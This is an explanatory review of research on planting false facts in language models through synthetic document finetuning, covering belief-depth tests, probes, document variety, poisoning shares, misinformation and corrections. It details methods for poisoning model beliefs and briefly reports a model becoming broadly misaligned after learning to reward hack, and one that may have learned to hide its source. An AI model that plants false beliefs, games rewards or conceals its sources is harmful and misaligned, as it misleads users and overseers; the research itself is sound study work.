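The small models trained on contradictory arithmetic had no earlier knowledge for a false statement to displace. Researchers use synthetic document finetuning to test whether a model that has already learned a fact can be trained to believe a false claim that contradicts it. They generate many documents that all treat the claim as true, then continue training a finished model on them. This lets them control how many documents make the claim, how much the documents vary and whether they agree, which nobody controls on the web.

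Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and measured the depth of the resulting beliefs. Belief depth covers generality (whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly), robustness to scrutiny and challenge, and how closely the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

### Four classes of false fact

A claim should be harder to plant if it contradicts more of what the model has learned, so the researchers sorted their false facts by plausibility.

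| Class | Example | Conflict with the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None, because the training text ends earlier |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Contradicts news reports but not basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge |
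| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

For each fact, they used a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, and they compared three ways of getting the fact into the model. Prompting added to the system prompt the best of 20 persuasive texts written by Claude. Direct weight editing used AlphaEdit, a method similar to ROME and MEMIT. Synthetic document finetuning used 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

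### A cake baked at 450 °F

One planted fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C) instead of 350 °F (177 °C). To test how well the belief generalized, Slocum and colleagues set tasks in which the temperature mattered but the prompt didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. They also asked what heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs, which depend on the temperature, and asked for a rough estimate of bakeries' equipment maintenance budgets, which depend on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

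Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses. Both prompting and document finetuning produced models that often used the planted facts in all three kinds of task, though less often for egregious facts. Some planted facts affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. The planted facts also carried over fully to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

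Direct weight editing did poorly, often planting only one aspect of a fact. Similarly, edits to the current year changed either the year a model stated or the verb tenses it used, but not both.

The results for events after the cutoff should be discounted somewhat. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and planted accounts in which those events never happened. Even the unaltered model often favoured these accounts, because they were more plausible than what really happened.

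### Scrutiny, debate and longer reasoning

Prompting and document finetuning produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. One planted fact was that in August 2022 Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights, by 52% to 48%. They had actually rejected it. The prompted model now answered that the voters had rejected the amendment, while the document-trained model still gave the false result and the invented percentages.

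The document-trained models also kept most of their planted facts through a four-turn debate in which Claude pointed out contradictions. When asked to find the errors in a text that repeated a planted fact, they usually missed that error unless the fact was one of the least plausible. The models were much less likely to keep egregious facts, such as the false law of gravity.

A model could pass these tests by pretending to believe the false fact. Slocum and colleagues told an unaltered model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, it gave the false answer much less often than the document-trained models did, so those models were probably not just pretending.

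Evidence was more effective than argument at getting the document-trained models to give up their planted facts. They gave up many of them when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. But a search result containing the false account swayed the unaltered model about as strongly on most kinds of fact. As with outdated documents, the fact that a search result changed the models' answers is therefore weak evidence that the planted beliefs were shallow.

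Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, kept its planted facts even when the researchers told it to think critically and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. One response about the cake mentioned that 350 °F was common advice but still settled on 450 °F. The model's reasoning switched from one version of a fact to the other in no more than about 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that current reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning what they recall, but that future training might. Larger models adopted the planted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

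### What the activations show

The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the planted facts. For all but the most egregious, it usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. This would be stronger evidence of belief if the probe hadn't given much the same result for the prompted models, which abandoned their claims under pressure. The probe may detect which answer the model is about to support, whether or not the model believes it.

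Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe to detect any difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not planted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

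A model may still believe a false fact that a probe can detect. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked.

Belief-depth tests also don't predict every effect of a planted idea. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) planted the idea that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) is compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed the idea in related tasks and when challenged. But when later training taught it to reward hack, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Stating the same idea in the training prompts did prevent the misalignment.

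### False facts placed in the prompt

Training can make a model treat facts in its prompt more like its own knowledge. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on documents about roughly 1,000 false facts. Before each document, a labelled section of the system prompt stated the false fact. They then put new false facts in the same section. They counted the model as believing a fact only if it used the fact without naming the prompt as its source.

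The original model almost always mentioned the prompt when it went along with a false fact. The trained model often didn't, and on questions about consequences and rough estimates it did nearly as well as models trained separately on documents about each fact. The proportion of simple questions on which the model acted on a new false fact rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

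The trained model abandoned these beliefs more easily when challenged, however. The user first asked whether the model was sure, then told it that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The trained model kept its answer more often than the original model, but less often than the models trained on documents about the specific fact. Further training that penalised mentioning the prompt narrowed this gap but did not close it. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this extra training optimised almost the same behaviour they used to measure belief, so the model may have learned to hide its source.

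They also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the activations of the middle layers as the model answered. In the original model, a false fact in the prompt produced a strong signal. In the trained model, the signal was about as weak as it was for true facts. If this measure is reliable, a model can drop a claim under pressure without representing it as false.

### What the documents contribute

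Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. The models typically began to favour a planted fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 million to 5 million tokens. Plausible facts were well established by 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious ones continued to strengthen with more. On most tests, the probability the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how successfully different facts were planted.

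To find out which features matter, the researchers started with poor documents. These contradicted the full description in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained obvious flaws such as unfilled placeholders for names. Making the documents consistent with the description and stating the claim more directly each strengthened the planted belief substantially. Making the documents look more realistic helped much less. When asked, the original model could tell that many of them were artificial, but it still learned from them.

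Apparent credibility had little effect. Beliefs were about equally strong whether the documents named real institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, but also made the documents more generic. These results seem to conflict with the *Formality is Favored* experiments, in which Llama 2 preferred facts from newspaper-style text to facts from novel-style text. There, however, the sources contradicted each other, so style could influence which facts the model preferred, whereas the planted documents all agreed.

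### Literal copies and varied documents

Many different texts making one claim have a different effect from many copies of one text. In one comparison, researchers kept the total at 40,000 texts but changed how varied they were, from paraphrases of a single description to texts in many forms produced from many different instructions. Variety made little difference when the researchers asked the models about the planted fact directly, but it greatly increased how often the models used the fact in other tasks.

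A second comparison kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer documents and repeated each one more often. With 2,000 varied documents, the model would train on each about 20 times. For plausible facts, this implanted the belief about as well as 40,000 different documents did. For one egregious fact, the rate at which the model gave the false answer to open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50%.

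Exact repetition can replace new documents if the originals are varied enough and the claim is plausible. Copies of a single text would probably be enough to make a model answer a direct question wrongly, but would do less to make it use the false fact in other tasks. The tourism pages that repeat the old height of Mount Bartle Frere in almost the same words are duplicates of this kind. Deduplication can remove such pages, but not the differently worded documents that did most to make models use a planted fact in other tasks.

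### How long a planted fact lasts

An earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), examines what happens to false facts when training continues without them. The researchers inserted simple false statements, 100 times each, into the training of Google's PaLM 8B model. The model still gave the false answers thousands of training steps after the last insertion.

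They then wrote five longer passages that contradicted common knowledge, with 200 phrasings of each. The model could still predict the passages' unusual keywords 10,000 steps after it last saw them. Ten insertions were enough for it to retain some of the keywords that long. It forgot the passages much faster when the same keywords appeared in sensible statements or when the words were in random order.

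This result can still be consistent with the finding that implausible facts are harder to plant, because a model may easily retain a strange passage without readily accepting it as true. The study measured whether the model recalled particular words when given the preceding text, as in the completion test for "vegetative electron microscopy". However, the retained words did affect other answers. After learning a passage that said mammals appeared 79 million years ago, the model also used 79 for how fast mammals run.

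### The share of false text

All the planted documents on a given fact agreed, whereas web pages often disagree. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) mixed true and false statements about the same 52 facts, such as whether hockey players hit a puck or a ball. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts that were 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% false.

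The table gives the rates of false answers. About 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version, so the last column gives false answers as a share of those that matched one, assuming that 30% matched neither.

| False share of the training text | False answers | Approximate share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90–100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

The share of clear answers that were false roughly followed the share of the new text that was false. According to the abstract, "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" flips more than 55% of responses, but only the two highest doses flipped that many.

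The percentages also refer only to the new training text, not to everything the model was trained on. Churina and colleagues trained only on passages about the tested facts, so a 10% dose means that one in ten of those passages was false. The original training text presumably contained the right answers many times, yet a short period of training on false text outweighed it. Recent, concentrated training therefore seems to have more effect than the same number of documents scattered through pre-training.

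When all the training text was false, the models shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps. At four passages per step, that is about 77 passages per fact, far fewer than the thousands of documents needed in the larger Llama model. But these models were small, the facts were single words or numbers, and nothing else was mixed into the training text.

Preferences often changed abruptly after long periods of stability. The measure may explain part of this, because it records only whether the true or the false answer is more probable. A gradual change in probability therefore looks like a sudden reversal when one answer overtakes the other.

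Heavy training on the false documents also damaged the models. Early in training, they could defend a false answer with coherent reasons, such as the claim that helium has four protons. Later, they kept the false answers but produced repetitive fragments when asked to justify them, and their scores on a common-sense test fell sharply. A persistent false answer from such a model isn't good evidence of a deep belief.

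### From a false answer to a wrong decision

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether models act on the false facts they state. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country. Control models received matching true statements.

The test is a guessing game with eight city cards. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among four named cities, without seeing all the cards or knowing what its answers are for. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. The questions are designed so that one wrong answer can't change an otherwise correct choice. The table shows five of the models. "Control" models were trained on true statements and "false" models on false ones.

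| Model | Prefers the false capital in a direct test | Picks the false card, control / false | Picks the right card, control / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% / 4.9% | 91.4% / 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 84.2% / 78.9% |

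When tested directly, the models almost always scored the false capital above the true one, but they seldom chose it in the game. Part of this gap comes from the design of the tests. The direct test counts any difference in score, however small. In the game, the false card can normally beat the true one only if the answers to at least three of the four questions that separate them favour it, or two with a tie-break. But the gap was already present in the answers to single questions. On questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model's answers favoured the false one 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for control models.

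These results look weaker than those for the 450 °F cake. One likely reason is that the training statements followed fixed templates, while the cake documents described a whole world in which the claim was true. The experiments on variety found that near-identical texts change a model's direct answers more than its use of the claim. Another possible reason is that calling Berlin the capital of France is an egregious error.

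Training on false facts can also change a model's decisions when it still answers the direct question correctly. After less of this training, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still preferred the true capital for some countries, but its margin had nearly disappeared. Those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the model switched from the right card to the false one. Some other errors matched neither capital. Gemma 2's accuracy fell by 26 points, while its choices of the false card rose by only 10. When some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the combination can point to a third city.

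Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people over various matters and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests came up in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 included the number 183.

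Rewritten passages showed that the model could learn the false story and the false number separately. Passages with the true count of 24 but the words "arrests for arson" led the model to claim arson arrests in 58% of responses. Passages with the false count of 183 but accurate wording about the charges led to no claims of arson arrests, though 42% of responses gave the false count. Searching a model's answers for a known wrong number can therefore miss the false story that came with it.

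### Warnings and corrections

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every false document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A second version also listed which parts were false. Both versions weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others, although the model could identify the documents as false when asked. The only training examples that did not instill belief in any class of planted fact were conversations whose system prompt told the model to pretend that the false account was true.

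*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) found something similar with code. A model trained on insecure code labelled "DO NOT USE" produced insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, compared with 83.3% for a model trained on the code without warnings. But every output from the first model included the warning label. It had learned to write a warning followed by bad code, as in its training text, which is different from learning that the code is good.

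In both experiments, the text after the warning was false or harmful throughout, whereas most of an article that corrects an error supports the truth. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether later training on true statements repairs the damage. Leaving out the false statements was not enough, as false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after 2,048 further training updates on text that didn't mention the affected countries. Training on the correct capitals did restore the direct answers.

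Correction didn't always restore performance in the card game. In one experiment, the models first learned from text that contained false statements in place of the true ones. After correction, they preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Control models that received the same correction scored 88.4%.

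The corrected models chose the false card in only 25 of 825 games, so this failure doesn't show that the false capitals survived the correction. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost random, even when the correct answer was the same for either capital. Something in the sequence of false training and correction had damaged their ability to answer yes-or-no questions. When the false statements had appeared beside true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The main result comes from three runs of a single model, so it may not hold for others, but it is a reason to test more than the corrected fact.

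### Planted facts and ordinary errors

Few ordinary errors have as much support in training as a planted fact. Thousands of consistent documents assert the planted fact and explain away its awkward consequences, and the model is trained on them all in one short period at the end of its training. The error "vegetative electron microscopy" has much weaker support, since only 22 papers mention it. An old fact repeated across thousands of pages is closer to a planted one, but the same training text usually contains the newer fact as well.

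Concentrated training also makes a model bring up a claim unusually often. Without precautions, the document-trained models mentioned their planted facts even in distantly related conversations. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing web text into the training data and tagging the planted documents, but their models still raised the subjects somewhat more often than the original model. A model that had picked up the same error from scattered pages might never mention it unless asked.

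The order of training also matters. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) found that training a finished chat model on synthetic documents can blur its distinction between real and invented things. In one experiment, Qwen3 14B was trained on documents describing AI models with particular habits, such as promoting animal welfare. It then gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. For Harry Potter, the figure rose from 1% to 55%. Tagging the documents reduced this problem considerably, so the problem may have affected the results for the 450 °F cake less.

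Nutter and colleagues also found that planting five false facts in the chat model lowered its average score on tests of ability and tool use from 79% to 64%. They then trained the earlier, pre-trained version of the model on the same documents and added the resulting parameter changes to the chat model. This planted the facts slightly less strongly but left the score at 78%. Much of the damage therefore came from training the chat model directly rather than from the false facts.

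To imitate ordinary pre-training more closely, they trained the pre-trained model on an equal mix of the animal welfare documents and web text, then taught it to follow instructions. This model treated the invented things in the documents as real about as strongly as a chat model trained on them directly. But its belief in unrelated made-up things rose by only 5 percentage points, compared with roughly 30 for the chat model. It also showed the trained habit less strongly.

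A false claim learned before chat training can therefore survive that training, as an error from the web would have to. The side effects seen in chat models trained on false documents are less likely to be typical of ordinary errors. Although this setup is closer to how models learn errors from the web, it still put all the false documents into one short phase. A better test would scatter a realistic number of them through a full pre-training run, alongside pages that state the truth.
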